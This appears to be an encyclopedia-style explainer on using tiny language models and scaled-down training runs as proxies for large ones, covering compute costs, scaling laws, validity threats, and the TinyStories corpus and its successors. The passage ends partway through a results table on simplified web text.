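# Tiny language models and scaled-down training runs as stand-ins for large models

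## Why study a small language model in place of a large one?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The largest models cost so much to train that their developers can usually train each one only once, so they can't run the ordinary experiment of changing one thing, training again and comparing the results. Researchers therefore work with smaller models and infer from them how a large model will behave. They either train their own, some with a few million adjustable numbers compared with hundreds of billions in the large ones, or examine modest models that others have published. The inference sometimes fails at full size, and a good deal of research goes into predicting when it will.

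### How training works

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. How it processes them depends on its *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. The training software takes a batch of text, has the model assign probabilities to the next token at each position, and compares these with the actual next token. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the error, and moves the weight a small step that way. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over the whole body of text. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) class it as self-supervised training, since the text itself contains the right answers and nobody has to label anything by hand.

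The usual measure of the error is the *pretraining loss*, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over text held back from training, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1.4 if the probability was one in four, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, so a lower loss is better. Some papers instead report *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model gave equal probability to 20 tokens at every step.

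Before a training run starts, researchers must choose the network's architecture, the data, the *hyperparameters* (settings such as how much each step changes the weights), and the *seed*, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Together, these choices make up the *training recipe*. During the run, the software saves copies of the weights at intervals. These copies, called *checkpoints*, let researchers go back and see what the model could do at earlier points in its training, such as a tenth of the way through or halfway.

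### What a training run costs

The *compute* of a run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it takes. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* is short. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. To learn from the token, the software then works backwards through the network and computes two things at each weight: how the loss depends on the weight, and how it depends on the number that came into the weight, which the earlier layers need. Each of these costs another two operations, so the total is six.

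The rule leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in its context. In a network 8,000 numbers wide, attention accounts for most of the compute only when the context exceeds roughly 64,000 tokens. That threshold shrinks in proportion to the width, so very small models reach it at much shorter contexts.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to find how many tokens a model of a given size should get. They concluded that making the best use of a given compute budget requires doubling the tokens whenever the parameters double. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and had used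 the same compute. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because extra parameters and extra tokens reduce the loss at nearly the same rate.

With $D = 20N$ the formula becomes $C \approx 120N^2$. Ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip |
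|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 40 seconds |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 hours |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 days |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 62 years |

The last column is compute divided by hardware speed, a conversion that EleutherAI, a research group, gives alongside the rule of six. The speed used is 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 30 percent of the peak of one H800 chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that such a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, the 1-billion-parameter run would cost roughly $170 to $330 and the 70-billion-parameter run roughly $0.8 to $1.6 million. The top rows probably understate the chip time that small models need, because these models tend to leave much of a chip idle.

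Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the same arithmetic to compare training runs of different sizes. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. The last figure is 256 squared, because the largest model is 256 times the size of the smallest and compute grows with the square of model size. They train on 32 tokens per parameter rather than 20, which increases the compute for every run but doesn't change these ratios. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single GPU.

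At these sizes, a model's parameter count depends heavily on which parameters are included. A model stores a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, the *embedding table*, and often a second table of the same size at the output, which turns the network's final numbers back into probabilities. How To Scale Your Model works through a 16-billion-parameter model in which the two tables together hold under 2 percent of the weights. The smallest hand-designed model of Lourie and colleagues is 64 numbers wide and has a vocabulary of about 50,500 tokens, so its output table accounts for 3.2 million of its 3.5 million parameters. Their count includes the output table and an allowance for attention, but leaves out the input table because it is a look-up and needs no arithmetic. The same network would have about a hundred thousand parameters if neither table were counted, and more than six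 million if both were.

The square law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which many developers do not keep. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount, and that Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 10 times its own. Developers do this to get a smaller model that is cheap to run after training, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Training such a model therefore takes even more compute than its size suggests, and a small model trained on 20 tokens per parameter differs from it in length of training as well as in size.

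Companies that can afford large training runs still spend most of their research compute on other work. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of research compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The estimates for these three companies have wide margins of error, and they don't show how much goes to small runs, because the remainder also pays for larger experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released. Still, cheaper experiments would reduce the spending outside the final runs.

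### Three ways of working small

Researchers can simplify the training data until a tiny network can learn it. The best-known example is TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that Eldan and Li introduced in 2023. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) recommends it for work on a single GPU because small models trained on it still produce meaningful text. Such a model can handle the whole of a simplified language, but it differs from a large model in its training data as well as its size.

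Other researchers train no models themselves and analyse ones that others have released. Some developers publish whole families of models of different sizes, with many checkpoints from each training run. The great advantage of this approach is that the models can be quite large. The drawback is that researchers cannot change how the models were trained and often do not fully know how it was done, because developers who publish a model's weights commonly withhold the mix of its training data.

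A researcher can also train small models and extrapolate the results to a large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *proxy model* for a model that follows the original recipe with far less compute, often by orders of magnitude. The *target model* is the large model that researchers want to learn about. The simplest version of this approach assumes that a change which helps the proxy helps the target equally. A more careful version measures the change at several sizes and extends the trend, usually with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, tokens or compute. Another version keeps the target's full size and cuts only the number of training tokens. Under the paper's definition, a TinyStories model is not a proxy for a frontier model, because children's stories are not a scaled-down version of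 the frontier model's data.

### From a small result to a claim about a large model

König and colleagues treat all such research as causal inference, the study of what difference an intervention makes. They write $\psi$ for the training recipe, $a$ for a *treatment*, meaning one deliberate change to that recipe, and $y$ for the outcome of interest, such as a test score. The outcome with the change is $y(a)$ and the outcome without it is $y(\varnothing)$. The *treatment effect* is then

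$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

or in words, the average outcome of the recipe with the change minus its average outcome without. ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance variation between runs.) The $\psi$ deserves attention. An effect belongs to a particular recipe, size included, and the formula has no room for the effect of a change in general.

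Suppose a laboratory plans a 70-billion-parameter model and wants to know whether replacing a tenth of its web text with mathematics would improve its score on word problems. The ideal experiment would train the full model several times with each mix, but the laboratory cannot afford that. Each cheaper substitute can go wrong in its own way, and König and colleagues sort these dangers under four headings from the social sciences.

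An estimate has *statistical validity* if it is reliable despite how few and how noisy the runs are. Suppose the laboratory trains one pair of 100-million-parameter models, and the mathematics version scores 27 percent while the other scores 25. It then trains a second pair with new seeds, and the mathematics version scores 24 percent while the other scores 26, which suggests that the first difference was noise.

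A reliable difference between models may still be caused by something other than the factor being studied, which is a problem of *internal validity*. Suppose the laboratory trains no models itself and compares forty published ones. The models trained on plenty of mathematics consistently score higher, but they are also newer, and their developers filtered the rest of the data better, so the laboratory cannot tell what the mathematics contributed. König and colleagues describe a real example. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data towards the benchmarks, so the improvement may not come from better architecture.

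*External validity* is whether a genuine effect carries over to the training recipe one cares about. The laboratory now trains twenty pairs of small models properly, and replacing a tenth of the ordinary text with mathematics consistently lowers the score averaged over seeds. The finding is correct for models of that size, because they gain nothing from the mathematics and have less ordinary text to learn from. The same change might well have helped a model with 70 billion parameters.

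A study has *construct validity* if its treatment and outcome are the ones in the question. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how including mathematics in pretraining affects a model. To avoid a new pretraining run, it trains a finished 70-billion-parameter model a little further on mathematics and sees the score rise. This result shows how a finished model responds to extra training, which may differ from the effect of mixing in mathematics from the start. Privacy research has run into this problem. Many studies estimate how much a model leaks about its training texts by fine-tuning it on some texts several times. König and colleagues argue that these studies overestimate the leakage, because a model tends to forget examples that it saw once, early in pretraining.

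For a proxy experiment the argument is a chain. Let $\hat\beta$ be the difference that the researcher measures, $\beta$ the difference that endless repetition would give, and $\psi'$ the small recipe. Then the claim about the target needs

$$\hat\beta \approx \beta, \qquad \beta = \tau(a, y; \psi'), \qquad \tau(a, y; \psi') = \tau(a, y; \psi)$$

which are statistical, internal and external validity in that order. The last equation is stricter than many purposes require. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two options needs the two effects to have the same sign, and someone with a trustworthy trend can let the effect change with size so long as it changes predictably.

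Proxy models do well on the first two links. They take little compute to train, so a researcher can train enough of them to average out the noise. The researcher also decides which runs get the treatment and holds the rest of the recipe fixed, so any systematic difference between the two groups must come from the treatment. Construct validity is usually safe too, since the treatment and the outcome are the same as in the original question. These advantages depend on using the saved compute for more runs. Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 256 runs take 1/256 of the compute of a single run at a billion.

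More small runs do not strengthen the third link. Runs between 4 and 34 million parameters establish the trend between those sizes, but many different curves can fit that range and diverge at larger sizes. Researchers can test an extrapolation by holding back the largest runs and predicting them from the rest, but only up to the size of the largest run. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law on models of up to 34 million parameters, and it held at 268 million, about eight times larger. When they repeated such fits with independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged beyond it. A 70-billion-parameter target is still about 260 times larger than the 268-million-parameter model. The problem is worst for an *emergent ability*, which stays at chance level in smaller models and appears only beyond some size, because every treatment then has zero effect in every proxy.

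König and colleagues hold that only experiments at larger scale can settle whether an effect carries over. They add that researchers who announce a "scaling law" have usually claimed external validity without showing it. The field does have a good track record of predicting pretraining loss from small runs. For example, Bi and colleagues at the Chinese developer DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute. Such a record applies only to the outcome predicted and the kind of training recipe used. Several groups have found that a fitted law stops holding when the mix of training data changes.

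The final run of the target model yields $y(a)$, the outcome with the option the small runs favoured, which the developer can compare with the forecast. The developer never observes the control outcome $y(\varnothing)$, because nobody pays to train the rejected option at full size. The forecast can therefore be accurate even if the developer chose the worse option, and finding that out would require training both at full size.

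## How can a model of a few million parameters write coherent English?

GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, language models with about 125 million parameters each (including embeddings), rarely produce more than a few words of consistent English, even after long training on broad collections of text, much of it from the web. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, considered two explanations. Coherent English might be too complicated for a network that small, or the network might have room for English but not for everything people write about as well. A model trained on Wikipedia, for example, must also store facts from every field Wikipedia covers. To distinguish between these explanations, Eldan and Li built a corpus that keeps the grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning of English but covers far fewer subjects.

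### Stories in a small child's vocabulary

Eldan and Li told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the stories using only words that a typical three-year-old would understand. Without further constraints, such models write much the same story again and again, even at a high *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). So Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words, sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives, and asked for one random word of each kind in every story. If the list splits evenly, that allows 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million, different combinations. They also asked for a random selection of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a moral or a bad ending.

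One prompt required the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations. *Regional Tiny Stories* (Patil, Inamdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection has about 2 million stories. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports an average length of 175 words for these stories, which gives a total of roughly 350 million words.

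A second version, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions before each story, using a random subset of four kinds: words to include, a sentence to include, features, and a summary of a line or two. Eldan and Li also made a variant in which no entry combined a word list with a summary, to test whether a model could follow both at once without having seen them together. In the one result they print, from a model of 33 million parameters, the summary describes a bus that is jealous of a shiny new car and has an operation to go faster. The model's story uses all three required words, and the bus envies the car and befriends it, but the story leaves out the operation.

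### Marks out of ten

Most tests of language models require only a word or short phrase as the answer, so they reveal little about whether a model can tell a story. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 mark stories instead. They wrote about 50 story beginnings by hand, usually breaking off mid-sentence so that even the next few words would test grammar. The small model wrote 10 completions of each. Eldan and Li gave GPT-4 the beginning and the completion, and told it that a student had written the completion. GPT-4 first assessed the completion in words, then marked it for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning. Each score is therefore an average over about 500 completions. For the Instruct models, they used 50 sets of instructions, and GPT-4 marked how well the story followed them and whether the plot made sense.

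The models vary in width and depth. *Width*, or hidden size, is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. *Depth* is the number of layers. Each layer first lets a token draw information from earlier tokens (attention), then processes each token separately. In the usual design, a layer of width $d$ has about $4d^2$ weights for attention and about $8d^2$ for the separate processing, so $L$ layers have about $12Ld^2$. The second column of the table applies that formula to the 12-layer models.

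| Width (12 layers) | Parameters outside the embedding tables | Loss | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.6 million | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 |
| 128 | 2.4 million | 1.62 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 |
| 256 | 9.4 million | 1.34 | 7.80 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 512 | 38 million | 1.19 | 8.46 | 9.11 | 6.90 |
| 768 | 85 million | 1.18 | 8.30 | 9.20 | 7.00 |
| 1,024 | 151 million | 1.22 | 8.43 | 8.98 | 7.05 |
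| *GPT-2 large* | *774 million in all* | – | *6.43* | *6.04* | *4.30* |
| *GPT-4* | *unknown* | – | *8.75* | *9.93* | *8.21* |

The largest jump is in consistency, from 4.75 to 7.20, as the width goes from 64 to 128. At that point the model already outscores GPT-2 large on every measure. The comparison favors the small model, since all the prompts are beginnings of children's stories and GPT-2 also trained on other kinds of text. Still, the architectures and the training procedure were essentially the same, so the gap comes mostly from the data. The scores show that a model can write coherent English about toys, pets and parks without hundreds of millions of parameters, but not how many it would need to write coherently about everything.

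Eldan and Li conclude that models learn grammar first, then consistency, then creativity. The evidence that creativity comes last is good. They rescale each score so that 0 is the worst model in the table and 1 is GPT-4. At width 512, creativity reaches only 0.75, while grammar is at 0.93 and consistency at 0.89. The order of grammar and consistency is less clear. Grammar leads by 0.42 to 0.31 at width 64, but the two are nearly equal at 128 and equal at 256. Better evidence that grammar comes first is that its score levels off earlier in training than the other two.

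Small differences in these marks mean little. At width 768, the models with 8 and 12 layers have the same loss but get 8.62 and 8.30 for grammar. Loss rises slightly at the largest width, but extra width may still help. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the biggest may have needed more.

### How far to trust the grader

GPT-4's marks for individual completions can be odd. In one prompt, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and a park ranger sees her stuck at the top. A one-layer model continues that "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy", which scored 7 out of 10 for consistency. GPT-4 gave only 4 to a two-layer model that has Lucy explain herself to the ranger and climb back down the fallen ladder, which is also wrong but much less so.

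Averaging over 500 completions removes most of that noise, but not bias. GPT-4, the grader, wrote part of the training corpus, so it may give higher marks to prose that resembles its own. Eldan and Li point out that marks rise as the loss falls, and the loss involves no grader. But the loss is measured on held-out TinyStories, so it also depends on how closely a model matches text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Marks from human readers would help check for this bias, but Eldan and Li report none. Anyone who reads the completions can see the large effects, but a difference of a few tenths between the marks of two good models is less reliable.

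Marks from different studies are not comparable, because Patil and colleagues graded with the newer GPT-4o, while Finke and colleagues used a GPT model with different questions and a scale of 0 to 100.

### Width for facts, depth for context?

Models with only one layer are much worse at following instructions. At width 768, a one-layer model scores 5.81, a two-layer model 7.97 and a four-layer model 8.44, and adding more layers does not raise the score further. Eldan and Li suggest that following instructions depends heavily on attention across the whole text. The second layer probably helps because attention in the first layer can use only the identity of each earlier token, while attention in the second can also use information that the first layer has combined from several tokens.

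A prompt that requires keeping track of people shows the handicap. In it, Alice and Jack meet a girl in a red dress, who says, "Hi, I'm Jane. What are your names?" The model sizes below are the ones Eldan and Li give, and they seem to include a reduced embedding table.

| Model | Completion |
|---|---|
| 1 million, 8 layers | Jane asked, "Do you want to play with me?" |
| 2.5 million, 8 layers | Alice smiled and said, "My name is Daisy. What's your name?" |
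| 8.3 million, 8 layers | Alice said, "I'm Alice. What's your name?" |
| 28 million, 8 layers | Alice smiled and said, "I'm Alice and this is Jack." |
| 21 million, 1 layer | Jack smiled and said, "I'm Jane. Nice to meet you!" |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Jane said, "Jack and Kate" |

The 8.3-million-parameter model gets Alice's name right but then generates a request for a name that Jane has just given. The one-layer model, which is more than twice as large, uses the wrong name.

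Eldan and Li tried 24 prompts: nine on common facts, nine on reasoning and six on context. The one-layer model completed some of the factual prompts correctly but none of the context prompts. The 1-million-parameter model, which has 8 layers but is only 64 wide, completed several of the context prompts correctly but none of the factual ones. They infer that factual knowledge depends more on a model's width, and context-tracking more on its depth.

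Twenty-four prompts with one completion each are thin evidence for this conclusion, and the authors scored the completions themselves. The factual results are also erratic. The 8.3-million-parameter model gives French as the language of France, but the 28-million-parameter model gives English. The two models most important to the argument differ about twentyfold in total size as well as in shape.

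The main results allow a fairer test of the second half of the claim. A network with $L$ layers of width $d$ has about $12Ld^2$ weights outside its embedding tables, so doubling the width and cutting the depth to a quarter leaves that number unchanged. Eldan and Li happened to train several pairs of models that differ in this way.

| Parameters outside the tables | Deeper model | Wider model | Consistency (deeper / wider) | Instructions (deeper / wider) |
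|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 64 wide, 8 layers | 128 wide, 2 layers | 4.45 / 4.75 | 4.34 / 5.23 |
| 1.6 million | 128 wide, 8 layers | 256 wide, 2 layers | 7.10 / 7.20 | 6.87 / 7.23 |
| 6.3 million | 256 wide, 8 layers | 512 wide, 2 layers | 8.02 / 7.90 | 7.92 / 7.76 |
| 12.6 million | 512 wide, 4 layers | 1,024 wide, 1 layer | 8.50 / 7.47 | 8.34 / 6.09 |
| 25 million | 512 wide, 8 layers | 1,024 wide, 2 layers | 8.95 / 8.52 | 8.05 / 8.04 |

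The deeper model is clearly better only when the other model has a single layer. Otherwise the two are close, and at the smallest size the wider model is ahead, though it also has the advantage of a larger embedding table. So most of the apparent effect of depth is the difference between one layer and two. More depth may also improve consistency at 25 million parameters. The comparison can't settle the claim about facts, because GPT-4 didn't score them separately.

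### Are the models copying?

To test whether models could be earning high marks by reciting their training stories, Eldan and Li cut 100 of those stories after roughly the first 40 percent and had models write new endings. The new endings shared few word pairs with the original ones, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appear nowhere in the training corpus. Eldan and Li also searched the whole corpus for the story closest to each new ending. In the example they print, the closest story shares 29 percent of the ending's word pairs and is about different children with different toys.

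This rules out verbatim copying and copying with only the names changed. Eldan and Li concede that the models could still be reusing plots with new details, which they found no way to measure. The distinction between a reused plot and a new one may not be sharp in a corpus this uniform, since a new story in the style of TinyStories will nearly always share its plot with some training story.

Each model in these demonstrations took at most 30 hours to train on a single V100 GPU, which attracted researchers who wanted something simple to study. Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that working on such models was like sequencing the fruit fly genome instead of the human one. Eldan and Li reported that the roles of their models' components were easier to identify than those in GPT-2 XL. They also used the corpus to test design choices. They found,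 for instance, that the best model size for a given amount of compute follows a power law, as it does for large models, though they had few data points to fit.

### How large is TinyStories-33M?

Finke and colleagues count 68 million parameters in TinyStories-33M, the Eldan and Li model that later studies most often use for comparison. Its 4 layers are 768 wide and hold about 12 × 4 × 768² = 28.3 million parameters. Its embedding table has a row for each of 50,257 tokens and holds another 38.6 million, which brings the total to 66.9 million. Hugging Face's *Llama TinyStories* page, for a later model of the same width, depth and vocabulary, lists exactly these totals with and without the table. The weights file is also too large for 33 million parameters, which would fill 132 megabytes at four bytes each. Hugging Face's *TinyStories-33M* page lists it at 291 megabytes.

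The parameter counts in the TinyStories models' names seem to include a smaller embedding table than the published models have. Eldan and Li write that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens. Their smallest model, 64 wide with 8 layers, has 0.39 million parameters in its layers, and a 10,000-row table would add 0.64 million. The total is 1.03 million, and they call it the 1M model. The same sum for the 33M model gives 36 million. Finke and colleagues say instead that the names leave out the embeddings, but the 33M model has 28 million parameters without them, which is further from its name. If the names do count the smaller table, about 31 million of the published 33M model's 68 million parameters belong to tokens that never appeared in its training.

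The choice of which parameters to count can reverse a comparison between models this small. The 1M model would have 3.6 million parameters with a full 50,257-row embedding table. Finke and colleagues recommend counting every parameter when searching for the smallest model that writes grammatical English.

### Repairing the corpus

The three random words vary what happens in a story, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still often begin it in the usual way. Finke and colleagues found that 59 percent of TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time" and 17 percent contain "a little girl named". The corpus also has duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence, and it has no labels for finding, say, all the stories about betrayal. *Introducing SimpleStories*, a page by one of the co-authors, adds that complex and misspelled words appear despite the restriction on vocabulary.

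Their replacement, SimpleStories, contains about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt sets a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device. The paper's example asks for stories about responsibility that include secret societies, in a lyric style, with inner monologue. Half of the prompts also ask for a particular grammatical construction, and a third give the author a persona. To vary the openings, the prompt sets the part of speech and first letter of the first word, for example a noun beginning with p. The most common four-word phrase is now "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5 percent of stories. The language is slightly harder than in TinyStories, with a reading grade of 3.1 compared with 2.6.

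The settings in the prompt also serve as labels for the story, though not all of them are reliable. When GPT-4o-mini guessed the settings from the finished story, it got the topic right 49 percent of the time but the style only 14.5 percent. With 23 styles to choose from, 14.5 percent is well above chance, and Finke and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because they did not try to improve the guesser. Even so, it would be sensible to read a few "lyric" stories before selecting stories by that label.

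The new models range from 1.25 to 35 million parameters in total. They use a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens, built around common English prefixes and suffixes such as "un" and "ing". The GPT grader scores their stories higher than those of TinyStories-33M, although the older model comes close to the best new model in grammar.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the stories. Finke and colleagues retrained their 35-million-parameter model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which enlarged it to 65 million parameters. The version with the small vocabulary scored 26.7 points higher in coherence and 27.5 points higher in quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, so the vocabulary alone has a very large effect. They acknowledge that they did not train a model on TinyStories with a small vocabulary of its own, and without that run the effects of the corpus and the tokenizer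 cannot be separated. The grading also complicates the comparison, because each model wrote its own stories rather than completing common prompts. A model trained on more original stories therefore gets higher marks for originality.

### Smaller models and other languages

Finke and colleagues claim that their 1.25-million-parameter model has the fewest parameters of any that writes grammatical language. It is the smallest they trained, but they didn't search for the lower limit. Andrej Karpathy has published a model on Hugging Face with 260,000 parameters, including embeddings. It has 5 layers and a width of 64, and he recalls that training it on TinyStories took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU. Its vocabulary has 512 tokens, so its embedding table has only about 33,000 parameters. Its loss is 1.30, against 2.08 for Eldan and Li's 8-layer model of the same width, but the losses aren't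 comparable because tokens from such a small vocabulary are short word fragments, which are easier to guess.

Many of its sentences are grammatical, and their meaning tends to fail before their grammar does. For example, a boy "took a deep breath on a spoon" and a girl named Lily apologises to Lily. Karpathy writes that he is "mildly shocked we get this far". Whether this beats the 1.25-million-parameter model depends on how many errors a model can make and still count as grammatical, which the claims about the smallest model don't specify.

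Patil and colleagues repeated the experiment in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali. They had GPT-4o-mini write 2.2 million stories in each language, and they also machine-translated TinyStories into Hindi and Bengali. Models trained on the new stories did 15 to 30 percent better than models trained on the translations. Abilities improved in much the same order as in English. Grammar was good at widths of 64 to 128, the models finished their stories more reliably at 256, and context and creativity needed 512. A good grammar score doesn't guarantee a good story. In a Hindi sample from a model with 5 million parameters, a boy gathers his toys and makes them fly, and most of the sentences contain the word for "toy".

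In that study too, most of the parameters in the smallest models are embeddings. The vocabulary has 68,096 tokens, so even at width 64 the embedding table takes more than 4 million parameters, over nine-tenths of the 4.46 million in the smallest model. The design that Patil and colleagues recommend has 54 million parameters, of which only about 19 million are outside the table. They also estimate that Marathi needs 20 to 30 percent more parameters than Hindi or Bengali to score as well, and attribute this to its grammar, which builds long words out of many parts. Differences between the languages in story quality, tokenizer fit or GPT-4o's grading could also produce this gap.

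New corpora continue to appear. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) applies the idea to Romanian, with synthetic moral tales. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) offers stories in 17 South Asian languages for models of 10 to 200 million parameters, but with far less text than the English original. Even the languages with the most text have under 10 million tokens each. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of half a million parameters, so training larger models would mean repeating the same stories many times. Some of the counts also look wrong. The Gujarati stories average 767 tokens, but the Manipuri ones average 15, which is very short for a story.

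Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Design and Analysis of few Million Parameter Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models of up to 28 million parameters on Simple English Wikipedia rather than fiction. They aimed for simple, coherent text on general knowledge, and they describe the models' ability to generalise as limited. Their corpus restricts the language but covers a wide range of subjects. TinyStories restricts both, and its prompts also impose a narrow form, so it is unclear from its models' success which restriction made the difference. Many readers have credited the simple language, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) dispute this interpretation in *Readability ≠ Learnability*.

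## Do small models learn better from simple text?

At least three features of TinyStories could explain why such small models can write similar stories well. The stories use simple language, they cover a narrow range of subjects, and a language model wrote them, which makes their phrasing more repetitive than if many different people had written them.

To tell these explanations apart, one would vary the language, the range of subjects and the author separately. Two settings of each make eight possible corpora. One would train the same small networks on equal amounts of each, then compare corpora that differ in a single respect. The main experiments cover five of the eight combinations:

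| Corpus | Language | Subjects | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories and close imitations | easy | narrow | language model |
| Adult stories from the same template | hard | narrow | language model |
| Educational web pages, Wikipedia | hard | broad | people |
| The same web pages in simpler words | easy | broad | language model, rewriting people |
| Transcripts of talk with young children | easy | narrow | people |

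### Adult stories from the children's template

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried to vary only the difficulty of the language. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write two collections of short stories, each totaling about a billion tokens. Both collections followed the TinyStories method of requiring certain words and story features. They prompted the model to use words a five-year-old would understand for LlamaTales-Jr, and to write fiction suited to college graduates for LlamaTales-GRE. The required words for LlamaTales-GRE were of the kind tested in the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates a school grade from word and sentence length, puts LlamaTales-Jr at grade 2.2 and LlamaTales-GRE at grade 9.6.

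They trained networks with 262,000 to 33 million parameters (excluding embeddings) for ten passes through each collection. Each model then continued excerpts from held-out stories, and a larger Llama model scored the continuations for coherence from 1 to 100. The 33-million-parameter model trained on adult stories scored about as high on them as Llama-3.1-70B, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters. It also scored about as high on adult stories as the model trained on children's stories did on children's stories, so a small network doesn't need easy words to write coherently.

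The adult stories even seemed quicker to learn. Models trained on them scored above 85 after one pass through the data, while models trained on either children's collection started lower and caught up over later passes. Some of this lead may come from the grading, because the grader gave the adult training stories themselves 94.4 and the children's stories about 90. A model that imitated the adult stories would therefore score higher than one that imitated the children's stories equally well.

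Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that how well small models learn from text depends on its statistical simplicity, meaning how often the same sequences of tokens recur. In about a billion tokens, LlamaTales-Jr has 110 million distinct four-token sequences, LlamaTales-GRE has 161 million, and FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, has 574 million. They also divide the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text. This ratio is close to 1 for models trained on the machine-written collections and much lower for those trained on web text.

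That comparison doesn't show that repetition is the cause. The corpora fall into two clusters, web text and machine-written stories, which also differ in their range of subjects and their authors. Any property that separates the clusters would predict the ratio about equally well. Within the machine-written cluster, the adult stories have nearly 50% more distinct sequences than LlamaTales-Jr, yet the models learned them at least as fast.

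Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also generated collections of news, sports and history articles, and small models could learn each of these too. They didn't train a model on a mixture of the collections. A mixture of perhaps fifty such domains would cover a wider range of subjects, but the same language model would still have written all the text. If a 33-million-parameter model wrote coherently about all of them, machine authorship would look like the better explanation for why small models can learn such text. If it didn't, the narrow range of subjects in each collection would seem the more likely reason.

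### The same pages in simpler words

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, kept the subject matter the same instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, paragraph by paragraph, in simpler words and shorter sentences. When a rewrite was far too short or too long, they dropped the paragraph from both versions. The simplified corpus has 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many distinct words as the original. The rewriting lost some content. For example, one simplified comment no longer mentions that its writer was sitting in an office. By an automatic measure, though, 79 percent of the paragraphs stayed close to the original in meaning.

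They then trained models of six sizes on each version. In the table, the score from training on the original pages comes first and the score from training on the simplified pages second. The first column of scores is an average over seven language tasks, after further training on each task. The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, making one of them ungrammatical. A model passes an item by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50. The last column gives scores on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions on school science.

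| Parameters outside the embedding tables | Seven tasks | Grammar | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 67.4 / 67.1 | 67.8 / 66.9 | 33.3 / 31.9 |
| 58 million | 67.9 / 68.3 | 69.7 / 70.7 | 39.1 / 33.6 |
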